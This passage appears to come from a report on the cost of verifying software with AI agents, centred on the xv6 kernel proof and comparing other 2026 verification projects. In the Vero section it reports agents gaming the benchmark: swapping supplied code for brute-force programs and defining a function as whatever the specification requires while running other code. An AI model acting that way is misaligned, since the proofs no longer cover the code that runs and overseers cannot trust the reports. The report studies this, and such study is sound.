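- The kernel did not clear the processor's store of recent instructions before starting a program, so the processor could execute leftovers from a different program.
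- At start-up xv6 relied on a setting that its usual emulator switches on by default. Hardware that follows the RISC-V standard leaves it off, and the kernel did not handle what then happened.
- `grep` silently stopped searching when it met a line of 1,023 bytes or more.

Another bug violated none of the kernel's invariants. A request to kill process zero, which doesn't exist, marked an unused slot in the process table as killed, so a later process died as soon as it started. The researchers noticed this while writing the specification, because an accurate description of the code's behavior looked absurd. If they had copied that behavior faithfully into the specification, they would have preserved the bug.

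The bug in the RISC-V model allowed one core to accidentally restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed. The model's developers agreed that this was an error. Anyone else who relies on the model now benefits from the correction, but the bug also shows that even an official, widely shared part of the trusted base can be wrong.

The proof also helped with repairs. The bug that had stopped the agent in the file-allocation proof could make the system lose track of a file's record on disk until the next restart. The researchers had a fix but worried that it might break other parts of the file system. They added it to the official version of xv6 only after the whole kernel had passed verification with the fix in place.

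### What it cost

Over the 102 days, the two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day, totalling some 160,000 words. The agents worked for a combined 2,153 hours, including the time they spent waiting for Rocq. Up to eight sessions ran at once, and at least one agent was active for 1,272 hours, about 12.5 hours a day.

The agents wrote 1.27 million lines of Rocq, about 190 for every line of kernel code. Only 57% of those lines are about the kernel. Another 21% are about the RISC-V processor and the logic, and later projects could reuse them. The user programs and the console theorem account for another 21%.

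Much of the length comes from the agents spelling out the proof steps, which the researchers had them do so that Rocq could check the proofs faster. Human proof writers instead use commands that search for a proof, which are short to write but slow to check. An agent later translated the whole development into Lean, which made it about half as long and about five times as fast to check. The number of lines is therefore an even worse measure of difficulty here than it is for proofs written by people.

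The agents produced 235.3 million output tokens and read 174.3 billion input tokens, of which 171.8 billion were cached. They read far more than they wrote because an agent rereads its instructions, the files it has opened and its earlier steps every time it acts. On average, an agent read about 350,000 tokens for each message it wrote.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for all of this, through several flat-rate subscriptions to Claude. That is under $0.45 per line of kernel code. A company that verifies software on a large scale would probably have to pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5, a model from the family that directed the larger tasks, at $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens. At those rates the cost would be:

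- 2.5 billion uncached input tokens at $10 per million: $25,000
- 171.8 billion cached input tokens at $1 per million: $171,800
- 235.3 million output tokens at $50 per million: $11,765

The total is about $209,000 ($31 per line), roughly 70 times the subscription price. More than four-fifths of it pays for rereading cached text, and less than 6% pays for anything the agents wrote. The total therefore depends mostly on the price of cached input, which fell by three-quarters between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a further cut. The table shows what the same tokens would cost at several models' rates.

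| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million | Cached input, per million | Total for xv6 | Per line of kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $209,000 | $31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $80,000 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $64,000 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $104,000 | $16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $42,000 | $6 |

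The project probably cost less than $209,000 at list prices, because the researchers used Fable to direct large changes but gave many well-defined proofs and most of the work on speeding up Rocq to the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. They don't report how many tokens each model used. The Sonnet row doesn't show that Sonnet could verify a kernel for $42,000, since a weaker model working alone might have needed many more tokens or failed.

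Including other omitted items would raise the figure. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and about 9% of the sessions are missing from the count. If these used tokens at the same rate as the rest, they would add about a tenth. Putting text into the cache also costs more than ordinary input, up to twice as much, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. If that top rate applied to all the uncached input, the Fable 5 total would rise to about $234,000. Neither the subscriptions nor the token prices cover the rented servers that ran Rocq. A full check of the proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

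The largest cost missing from the $3,000 is the researchers' time. They did not report their hours, but if both worked full-time throughout, they spent about 0.56 person-years. At the two rates of pay implied by the seL4 papers, $139,000 and $245,000 a year, that time would cost $78,000 to $137,000, or $12 to $21 per line. Two MIT professors in 2026 may well cost more. By this estimate, people cost at least 25 times what the project actually paid for AI. Even if the AI were billed at Fable 5's list prices, people would account for more than a quarter of the total.

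### Why the comparison with seL4 is loose

The seL4 team spent 20.5 person-years on its proof, specifications and tools, about 37 times the human effort xv6 took under the same full-time assumption. If a person-year costs $139,000 in both cases, seL4 cost about $330 per line, while xv6 cost $12 with subscriptions or $43 at Fable 5's list prices. Verifying a line of xv6 was therefore roughly 8 to 27 times cheaper, a smaller gap than in human effort.

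In several ways xv6 was the harder target. Its proof covers eight cores, the hardware that translates memory addresses, and interrupts that arrive while the kernel is working. The original seL4 proof largely avoided these or assumed them away. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that seL4 also leaves complex parts such as memory management outside the kernel, so the proof doesn't cover them. The xv6 proof covers memory management, a file system and the disk driver. The MIT researchers, unlike the seL4 team, made few changes to their kernel beyond fixing bugs.

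The seL4 team, however, proved more about what its kernel does. It specified every kernel operation, while the xv6 specifications cover only what the researchers' theorems required. For example, they don't specify the exact text of the kernel's own messages, and they are no use for verifying a program that keeps using a file after another program has deleted it.

The MIT researchers also started with much better tools than the seL4 team had. Iris, the version of separation logic they used, first appeared in 2015, six years after the seL4 team finished its main proof, and the formal RISC-V model is even newer. The two researchers had also spent years verifying file systems that survive crashes, and their plan for xv6 follows one of those projects. So some of the saving over seL4 comes from a decade of other people's research and from the researchers' own experience, and the xv6 figures don't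 show how much comes from AI.

An owner of legacy software would have the tools but might lack the researchers' experience. Kaashoek had helped write the kernel he was verifying, so when a proof failed, the researchers could usually tell whether the code or the specification was wrong. They were also free to remove code that got in the way, and they deleted a debugging command that listed the running processes without taking the proper locks. The operator of a power grid would have to find out who still used such a command before deleting it.

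## Whether the lower price holds for other kinds of software

The xv6 verification covered one small kernel, and two experts ran it. In 2026, others used AI agents to verify cryptography, software libraries, smart contracts and parts of Linux. Their results confirm that agents can write proofs cheaply, but the price depends on how strong a property the agents prove, how much of the thinking people have already done, and whether the agents may change the code to make the proof easier.

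### New security software

Tobias Philipp of secunet, a German security company, wrote *The Prover Is the Judge*. He had agents build a collection of security programs in SPARK, the provable subset of Ada. A person wrote one component, a 1,800-line hash map, and the agents wrote the rest of the 77,700 lines.

SPARK's prover splits the work into small claims called proof obligations, for instance that a particular index stays within its array. All 49,280 obligations now have proofs. Automatic solvers proved nearly all of them but failed on a lemma about byte positions and an identity about rearranging bits, which an agent then proved in Isabelle.

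Most of the modules have only the weaker guarantee that AdaCore calls Silver:

| Part of the collection | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange, the hash map | Functional correctness |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for the code that reads certificates and web requests; absence of run-time errors for the signing code |
| Encryption and signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers | Absence of run-time errors; for one family, also that a signature made with a fresh key passes its own check |
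| Protocols for secure websites, private networks and remote login | Absence of run-time errors |

Philipp relied on tests for the rest, and they caught defects that the proofs had missed.

Philipp reports costs for three modules: the quantum-resistant schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and a prototype of SSH, the remote-login protocol. Together they took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI use. The SSH prototype alone has 3,800 lines, so the AI cost less than four cents per line. But all three modules have only the Silver guarantee, so this price isn't directly comparable to xv6's.

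The paper's best-known claim is that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than verifying by hand. That range comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and prove a comparable version, while Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours, a ratio of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions reduces the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only". An experienced developer might have been faster, and the ratio leaves out the cost of running the AI.

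### How much human time AI saves

Other projects report savings from about fourfold to 350-fold. A June talk from the developers of Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating all 1,276 statements in a textbook on programming theory from Rocq to Lean, with a proof that each translation matches its original.

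| Project | Human time with AI | Human time without AI | Ratio | Source of the "without AI" figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM | 6 to 12 hours | 240 hours | 20 to 40 | One junior developer's work |
| Move's borrow checker | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months | 4 to 5 | An estimate |
| Textbook translation, proofs only | 15 hours | 2.5 person-years | Over 350 | Typical productivity in earlier verification projects |
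| xv6 compared with seL4 | 0.56 person-years, if full-time | 20.5 person-years | 37 | A different kernel, with tools included |

The largest ratio is the least reliable. Theorem Labs, a verification company, counts only the 15 hours a person spent on six statements the models couldn't handle, and leaves out the work of building the system that generated the specifications and checked the answers. Nobody translated the textbook by hand for comparison.

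Sergey's ratio is the smallest, partly because the AI repaired proofs and filled in routine cases while Sergey had to find the new proof strategies. Just the reasoning about calls between functions took two days.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) gives another reason to distrust these ratios. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed agents that built and verified a compiler and a small multitasking system, and designed a processor to go with them. Partway through, Hickey calculated how much verification added to the cost, but withdrew the figure the same day because another run had changed it by a factor of 52.

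Hickey also measured human time more carefully than most, and counted about 37 hours over just under five days. The agents often worked unattended, including at night, but supervising them was still a full-time job.

### The price of a verified library

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of software. The researchers translated parts of 43 open-source projects into Lean, 30 from Python and 13 from languages made for verification. They prepared specifications for each project, 2,705 in all, which people reviewed. An agent had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. In a second version of the test, the agent received the code and only had to write the proofs.

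The table shows results for the first version, except for the two median columns, which combine both.

| Agent | Projects fully verified, of 43 | Cost per verified project, including failures | Median cost of a successful run | Median cost of an unfinished run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | $106 | $43 | $53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | $248 | $42 | $53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | $317 | $9 | $15 |
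| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | $464 | $25 | $16 |

The $42 and $43 medians understate what a buyer would pay, because nobody knows in advance which runs will succeed. Agents that finished tended to finish early, while the others kept spending until time ran out. Ten projects that no agent completed in either version of the test accounted for 23% of all spending. The costs are also partly estimates, since 223 of the 344 runs hit the time limit before reporting their usage.

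The verified programs were small. GPT-5.5 at its higher setting wrote a median of 65 lines of code per project, with over a thousand lines of proof. Dividing $106 by 65 gives roughly $1.60 per line of code. That is more than the researchers paid per line of xv6 with their subscriptions, but far less than each line would have cost at Fable 5's list prices.

Preparing the specifications probably cost more than proving them. Ye and colleagues report that people spent several hours to a few days per project selecting code and reviewing the translations and specifications. At $139,000 per person-year, the lower of the two seL4 pay rates, one working day costs about $550. The AI used in preparation added about $60 per project.

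Even so, human reviewers had missed errors in 38 of the specifications. Agents exposed these errors by proving that the specifications could not hold. For example, one pair required the same function both to accept and to reject the character "=".

Agents may be able to beat the score of 27, since none of the four tested used Claude Fable, which the xv6 researchers relied on for their larger tasks. Spending more also helped. Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting tripled the cost and increased the number of fully verified projects from 2 to 27. Seven specifications of a contract that records deposits went unproved in an earlier round of testing, but all seven were settled in the later round.

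### Why some specifications resist

The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications, but a project counted as verified only if the agent proved all of its specifications. In one project, a piggy-bank contract with 23 specifications, every agent proved the same 17 and failed on the other six.

Each of the 17 is a claim about a single call to the contract, such as that nobody but the owner can smash the bank, or that nobody can insert a negative amount. An agent can prove such a claim by going through the possible cases. The other six are claims about everything that could ever happen on the blockchain. One is that whenever the contract has no payments waiting to go out, the balance it records equals the money it holds. As with seL4, most of the difficulty lies in the invariants. The proof needs one that every possible step preserves, and no agent found it.

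A study of Rocq proofs seems at first to contradict this. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs from the core of Iris, the logic behind the xv6 verification, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes per lemma, though the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. A person only had to start the run.

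The same system proved 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust's standard library and 318 about regular languages, a set of which earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. The original proofs are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. But the system's proofs differed from the published ones except in trivial cases, and it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to Lean. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription and do not report a cost in dollars.

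Unlike in the library test, experts had already written the lemmas. Each was a manageable step from those before it, and the model only had to fill in the proof. In the library test, the agents had to invent the lemmas themselves, and in successful runs these lemmas typically made up about 70% of the proof text. Agents proved a specification 84% of the time when it needed no such lemma, but 51% of the time when it needed a chain of four or more. Agents are therefore cheap and reliable when an expert has laid out the argument, but much less so when they have to work it out themselves.

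### Old code, proved as found

An agent that writes new code can make its own proof easier by choosing a simpler method. One project in the library test assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The supplied code used an efficient method that took 409 lines, and no agent could prove that its answers had the lowest total cost. When allowed to write their own code, three of the four agents replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment. That program is easy to prove correct, but for 20 workers it would have to try about 2.4 billion billion assignments. It passed because the specifications had no speed requirement.

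Ye and colleagues found five such substitutions. The agents proved all 250 specifications involved when they used their own algorithms, compared with 201 when they used the supplied code.

During development of the test, one agent went further and defined a function for finding the shortest route as "whatever answer the specification requires", which made the proof trivial. It then arranged for an ordinary algorithm to run in the function's place. The program gave the right answer on 20,440 test graphs, but the proof did not cover the code that ran. The researchers changed the grading to reject this trick.

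Verification was not much more expensive overall when agents had to prove code they were given. The best agent verified 25 projects with supplied code, at $119 each, and 27 at $106 each when it wrote the code itself. That is encouraging for owners of old software, but old C code is harder to verify than the supplied code, which was already in Lean, a language designed for proof, and did not run several tasks at once.

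Several groups have begun to verify production code as its programmers wrote it, but they say much less about cost. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust, rather than the original code, into Lean for verification. The Lean talk quotes Son Ho of Microsoft as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," but gives no hours or prices.

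Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) give a more sober account in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, although they work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification. They applied similar tools to eight pieces of cryptographic code. For one function they stated six theorems. An AI prover proved two, and the other four remained unproved. AI handled branches and simple arithmetic well, but people had to find the loop invariants and choose the specifications. When the tools couldn't translate a function, the team wrote a simpler version and verified that instead. Such a proof covers the original only if the two versions behave alike.

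The company later turned to Binder, the part of Linux that Android apps use to communicate with system services, which Binder's programmers had already rewritten in Rust. In *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, Klaus (2026) describes asking Binder's maintainer what would be worth proving. The maintainer named two properties: no input from an app should ever make the code panic, and clean-up should exactly match what the code had set up. By August 2026 the team had proved the first property for the code that decodes messages, after replacing one data structure that Aeneas couldn't handle, but had not yet proved the second. Rust makes up only about 0.2% of the Linux kernel, so even complete success with this method would leave nearly all of the kernel unverified.

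*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents study an existing program, decide what to specify, and write the specifications and proofs, with almost no human involvement. Syme works for GitHub, whose agent software runs the system. On three real codebases, the agents produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But the number of theorems doesn't measure how much of a program's behaviour they cover, especially when the agents choose what to prove.

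None of these projects gives a price for verifying production code, so the xv6 kernel remains the best-measured case of agents verifying existing C code.

### Why mathematics is an easier case

Agents have also produced very large formal proofs in mathematics. Hickey directed agents that wrote over 320,000 lines of Lean in 37 days, mostly on number theory. Axiom Math, an AI company, published a library of about 92,000 lines on the gaps between prime numbers. Anthropic's Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function in about a day and a half, using 31 million output tokens, about an eighth as many as the xv6 agents produced. Anthropic published a Lean proof of the result.

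These results show that agents can sustain long, difficult proofs, but they are a poor guide to the total cost of verifying software. One of the theorems in Hickey's collection, Chen's theorem, says that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Mathematicians settled on that statement decades ago, and it will never change. Someone who wants to trust the Lean version has to check that statement and the definitions behind it. For xv6, they would have to check about 4,600 lines. The owner of a payment system may have no such statement, and would have to write one and revise it whenever the law or the product changed.

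The statement to be proved can be wrong in mathematics too. Hickey's agents logged about 255 errors in their own designs and claims, including some in how they stated theorems, while Lean accepted no incorrect proof.

Translation comes closest of any software task to having a fixed statement, because the old program defines what the new one must do. Theorem Labs used this to generate the specifications for its whole textbook automatically. For a legacy program, however, such a specification would preserve the original's bugs, as happened with the USB camera code.

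## Working out what old software is supposed to do

Proving a program correct requires a written specification of what it should do, which the owners of old software rarely have. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) argues that the cost of writing specifications fundamentally limits the use of formal verification. It adds that the usual tools check code against a specification but give little help in checking whether the specification matches what people want. The second check is especially hard for legacy software because the people who knew what it was meant to do have often left.

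The code can't replace them, because it shows what the program does but not which parts of that its authors intended. In xv6, for example, the function that prints the kernel's own messages was written to avoid taking locks. Avoiding them caused the console bug described earlier, but *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* explains that the choice was deliberate. Students modify xv6 as coursework, and they need to see debugging messages even when their changes have frozen the process that holds the lock. Kaashoek, who co-wrote xv6, could judge that the verified version no longer needed to avoid locks. Someone who had inherited the code might not have realized that the lock was left out on purpose.

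Other programs also come to depend on behaviour that nobody planned. Suppose a billing program divides $100.00 among three accounts and drops the fractions of a cent, so the shares add up to $99.99. That may be a mistake, but a newer accounting program may add the missing cent back every night. If the owner specifies that the shares must add up to $100.00 and repairs the billing program to match, the proof will succeed, but the books will no longer balance because the accounting program will still add the cent.

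### COBOL has no single meaning

COBOL programmers declare how many digits each field holds. By default, the program drops any decimal digits that don't fit, but the programmer can ask for rounding instead.

Compiler settings can determine whether a program drops the leading digits of a number. If a programmer declares a two-digit field but stores it in binary, the computer has room for numbers above 99. Copying 123 into the field leaves 23 under one setting and 123 under another, so nobody can tell what such a program does from its source code alone.

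*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* quotes the developers of the GCC COBOL compiler, who say that a compiler for the pure 1985 standard "won't compile most existing COBOL code". Every vendor added extensions, and most sites use preprocessors that the standard doesn't cover. A useful formal model therefore has to match one vendor's dialect and one site's settings.

In *IRONPROOF*, Blain (2026) measured what can happen when the model is wrong. Blain's tool translates COBOL into Python and uses an automatic solver to try to prove that both programs always compute the same results. In August 2026, Blain took 49 COBOL programs that other people had written and that the tool had proved equivalent to their Python translations. Blain compiled the COBOL with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and compared its results with those of the Python. The results differed for 24 of the 49 programs.

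The main cause was that the tool's model gave numbers unlimited digits, while COBOL cuts them to fit the field. The solver had compared two descriptions that both ignored the cutting, so it found no difference. On 13 programs, the model's output matched GnuCOBOL's but the Python file's didn't, because the file called an empty function when run. Blain has since changed the tool without repeating the comparison with GnuCOBOL, so its current error rate is unknown.

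The tool's limited coverage is an even bigger obstacle. On two public collections of sample business software, 75 programs in all, it couldn't model a single program from start to finish. It could model only one of their 712 paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code).

### Starting from a published standard

Some software implements a public standard, which the software's owner can turn into a specification. The agents in the secunet project, whose low costs were reported in the previous section, worked largely from standards for cryptography and network protocols. *The Prover Is the Judge* nevertheless describes two serious defects that none of the proofs caught.

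One was in the SSH prototype. After two computers agree on a shared secret, each of them hashes four items together to make an encryption key:

- the shared secret, K;
- a hash of their opening exchange, H;
- a letter that identifies which key they are making, X;
- a session identifier.

The standard requires the order K, H, X, session identifier, but the agent swapped H and X. The prover had checked only for run-time errors, and hashing items in the wrong order causes none. The opening handshake also worked, because it depends only on H. The mistake appeared when the client exchanged messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense. If Philipp had tested the client only against a server built from the same code, both sides would have made the same wrong keys and exchanged messages without error.

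The second defect was in the quantum-resistant scheme FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. One routine packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's version always put two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Again every proof succeeded, and at the smallest size the program also passed its known-answer tests, which compare its output with officially published results. It failed the tests for the larger sizes, which revealed the error.

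A full specification copied accurately from the standards would have ruled out both defects. But in this project the agent wrote most of the specifications as well as the code, so it could have misread the standard once and repeated the error in both. Any tests the agent writes could repeat the error too. Philipp concludes that people's main remaining job is to compare the specification with the standard.

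Even an accurate copy may omit something important. An encryption program can return the right answer on every input and still reveal its key through how long it takes to run. Philipp's team had to build a separate timing test because the proofs covered only what the programs computed.

### Starting from tests and observed behaviour

Most business software implements no public standard, so its owner may have to use the program's tests as a partial specification. Blain gives an example of behavior that tests can leave unspecified. A COBOL program sets the tax rate by income bracket, with 24% for incomes above $100,525 up to and including $191,950, and 32% for anything higher. A faulty translation uses "less than" where the original has "less than or equal to". The translation passes tests with incomes of $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000, but at exactly $191,950 it computes a tax of $61,424 instead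 of $46,068.

The owner can get many more examples by running the old program. *SEDCoT* (2026) presents a system that translates COBOL into C, generates test cases, and uses an AI model to repair the translation when it fails any of them. Other tools turn observations into general rules. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes several, including Daikon, which monitors a program as it runs and proposes properties that held every time, for instance that a counter never went below zero. A tool can also examine how the rest of the program uses a function. If every caller passes a length of at most 16, the tool can propose that limit as a precondition.

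Rules inferred from observing a program are guesses based on a sample of its behavior. A payroll program observed from January to November may seem to follow rules that its December bonus run breaks. A person has to decide whether each proposed rule reflects a real requirement or only the data the program happened to process.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura suggests a different shortcut, in which a slow but obviously correct program serves as the specification and AI writes a fast version and proves that the two agree. This could work well for a tax table or an interest calculation, which an accountant could check in a page of simple code, but it doesn't help where nobody remembers the rule.

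### Letting AI infer the specification from the code

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes specifications for existing C programs. One agent plans which functions and loops need specifications, and another writes them into the file as annotations. The verifier Frama-C then tries to prove that the code satisfies them. If a proof fails, a third agent looks for the cause, which may be a weak specification of another function that the failing function calls.

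A fourth agent looks for specifications that are true but incomplete. It tests a specification by using Frama-C to try to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls to the function with the same input give the same result. If the proof fails, the specification may not fully determine the result.

Ma and colleagues tried this on 50 programs, averaging 456 lines each, from 14 real projects. With the model DeepSeek-V4, 96.8% of the specifications their system generated were correct, and they covered 89% of the reference specifications supplied with the programs. Each program took about 28 minutes and cost about $0.62, or roughly a seventh of a cent per line.

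In a second experiment, Frama-C used SpecAgent's specifications to prove 604 of 811 chosen properties. The 811 included 542 about run-time errors in three real programs, and Frama-C proved 386 of those. It proved all 140 for a program that reads digital certificates. An earlier team had spent five months specifying and verifying that program by hand.

"Correct" has a narrow meaning here, though. Ma and colleagues call a specification of a function's result correct if it allows everything the function actually does. Suppose a bank's terms impose a $25 fee once a payment is 30 days late, but a programmer wrote "more than 30":

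```c
/*@ ensures days > 30  ==> \result == 25;
    ensures days <= 30 ==> \result == 0; */
int late_fee(int days)
{
    return days > 30 ? 25 : 0;
}
```

The comment above the function is the kind of specification an AI would infer from this code. It matches the code exactly, so the proof succeeds. It also determines the result for every input, so it passes the two-call test. But it defines the bug as intended behaviour. If a programmer later corrects the code to match the bank's terms, the proof will fail and the correction will appear to be wrong.

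Proving that a program has no run-time errors mostly avoids the problem of working out what the program is supposed to do, because an error such as reading outside an array is a mistake whatever the program is for. The absence of these errors is therefore better suited to automatic specification than business rules are.

For business rules, someone has to compare the inferred specification with the bank's terms, and this check can cost far more than generating the specification. SpecAgent produced about 90 specifications per program. Reviewing them at only one minute each would take an hour and a half and cost about $100 at the lower seL4 pay rate, more than 150 times the AI bill.

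AI has a better chance of exposing a bug when it also has evidence of what people wanted. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) examined 188 specifications that AI had written from descriptions of programming problems. Five departed from the intended meaning, a lower error rate than in the human-written specifications that came with the problems. Tests on generated inputs had already removed two other faulty specifications that an AI judge had approved.

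Real software is harder to specify. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports a test on hundreds of known bugs from large Java projects, in which AI-written specifications caught one bug in eight. Such specifications are useful for finding bugs, but an owner couldn't treat them as a complete account of what a program should do.

### A good specification that still left gaps

The AI-written Lean version of zlib, called lean-zip, avoids the problem of recovering intent. Anyone can understand its main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, without studying zlib's old C code. (The theorem's one-gigabyte limit has nothing to do with compression. According to de Moura, the AI chose it because it made the proof easier to finish.)

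However, this theorem covers decompression only for data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not for files made by other programs or by attackers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to attack the library with such files. Claude received the code without its theorems or documentation, because it might have given up if it had known the code had been proved correct. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but two faults turned up.

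A ZIP archive of only 156 bytes could trigger either fault by giving a false size for its contents:

- **The archive reader could crash.** If the file claimed to contain several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the reader tried to reserve that much memory and the program stopped. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the claim with the size of the file.
- **Lean's runtime could overflow a buffer.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. If the file claimed 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and could read far more than that into them. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

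Both faults were outside the theorem, which is still true. The first was a missing specification, and a requirement that the reader never request more data than the file contains would have exposed it. The second was in the trusted base, so a better specification of lean-zip would not have helped.

### How much a person still has to read

The specifications of individual functions in xv6 total 85,030 lines, nearly 13 times the length of the kernel. If people had to check all of them, automating the proofs would save much less labour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich argue that this checking is unnecessary because the final theorem "cancels out" the intermediate specifications.

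Suppose function A calls function B. The proof of A assumes that B meets its specification, and the proof of B establishes this. Once the two proofs are linked, the result no longer depends on anyone having read B's specification, because the proof of A would fail if that specification were too weak, and the proof of B would fail if it required more than B's code does.

This saves reading, but people still have to get the intermediate specifications right before the proof can succeed. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the xv6 project. When the researchers set out to prove what `echo hello world` prints, they found that many of their specifications for kernel operations were too weak. They and the agent revised these specifications over many rounds, each lasting about an hour.

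Cancellation also can't expose a mistake that doesn't affect the final theorem. For example, the researchers noticed the bug in killing process zero only because they read that operation's specification.

A person still has to check the final theorem and every definition it uses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich count these lines but don't say how long a review would take. The table uses a guess of 50 to 200 lines an hour for a specialist's reading speed.

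| What the console theorem depends on | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Hours at 50 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the console may show | 1,591 | 8 | 32 |
| Models of the disk, the console hardware and the interrupt controller | 1,797 | 9 | 36 |
| Model of the whole machine and its shared memory | 1,202 | 6 | 24 |
| Initial contents of the disk | 37 | under 1 | 1 |
| **All the researchers' own definitions** | **4,627** | **23** | **93** |
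| Official model of a RISC-V processor core | 21,212 | 106 | 424 |

On this assumption, one person could read the researchers' definitions in about 3 to 12 working days. At the lower seL4 pay rate, that would cost $1,600 to $6,400, between half and about twice what the researchers paid for AI. A second reader would be worth the money, because a tired reader could easily miss something like the single bad assumption behind the empty crash-safety theorem.

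Reading the processor model would take another 13 to 53 days. Few owners would read it themselves, but they could share the cost of having it read, because the same model applies to any program for that kind of processor. Owners would also have to trust the tool that translates the model into Rocq and the script that copies the kernel's bytes into the proof.

A reviewer of another kernel on the same hardware could skip the hardware models and read only the description of what users should see. In xv6 that description is short because it covers a few simple commands. For a payment system it would have to include every rule about fees, limits, refunds and dates that the owner wanted to guarantee, and somebody would first have to find out what those rules are.

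An owner can shorten the list by guaranteeing less. *Intent Formalization* argues that one well-chosen invariant for a group of related functions can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. For a bank's ledger, such an invariant might be that a transfer never changes the total held in all accounts. The bank's staff could approve that quickly, even if nobody remembered how the old code worked, but it wouldn't rule out payments going to the wrong customer.

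## Translating C into Rust automatically, and DARPA's programme to do it

Translating C into safe Rust avoids some of this specification work. But Rust's memory-safety rules depend on facts about memory that C programmers rarely write down, so a translator has to work them out.

### What Rust requires and C leaves out

Every piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the memory automatically. A function can pass ownership to another part of the program, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. This prevents the program from freeing the same memory twice.

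Code can also borrow data through a reference. At any moment the compiler allows either one reference that can change the data or any number that only read it, and no reference may outlive the data. Suppose `totals` is a list of numbers that can grow:

```rust
let first = &totals[0];
totals.push(5);
println!("{first}");
```

Adding a number may move the list to a larger block of memory, leaving `first` pointing at freed memory. The Rust compiler rejects the second line because the third still uses `first`, but a C compiler would accept the same mistake.

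The C function below computes running totals. Given 3, 4 and 5, it returns 3, 7 and 12.

```c
int *running_total(const int *a, size_t n)
{
    int *t = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    if (t == NULL) return NULL;
    int sum = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        sum += a[i];
        t[i] = sum;
    }
    return t;
}
```

Its first line doesn't say that `n` is the length of `a`, that the result has the same length, or that the caller must eventually free the result. C programmers write `int *` for a pointer to one number or to a thousand, and for memory that the receiver must free or must leave alone. In Rust, the first line has to settle these questions:

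```rust
fn running_total(a: &[i32]) -> Vec<i32>
```

Here `&[i32]` is a borrowed array that carries its own length, and `Vec<i32>` is a list that the caller will own.

### One function through the pipeline

The simplest translators follow fixed rules. C2Rust, the best known, replaces each C construct with its nearest Rust equivalent. Tidied up, its version of `running_total` would look roughly like this:

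```rust
unsafe fn running_total(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> *mut i32 {
    let t = malloc(n.wrapping_mul(4)) as *mut i32;
    if t.is_null() { return null_mut(); }
    let mut sum = 0;
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < n {
        sum += *a.add(i);
        *t.add(i) = sum;
        i += 1;
    }
    t
}
```

This Rust code is no safer than the C, because its raw pointers still carry no length or owner. If `n` is too large, the function still overruns the array. *Automatically Translating C to Rust* (Hong and Ryu, 2025) explains that such translators rely on unsafe Rust. They can also fail outright on larger programs. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) ran C2Rust on 24 programs, most of them over 1,000 lines. It converted 21, of which 15 compiled and only five passed their tests.

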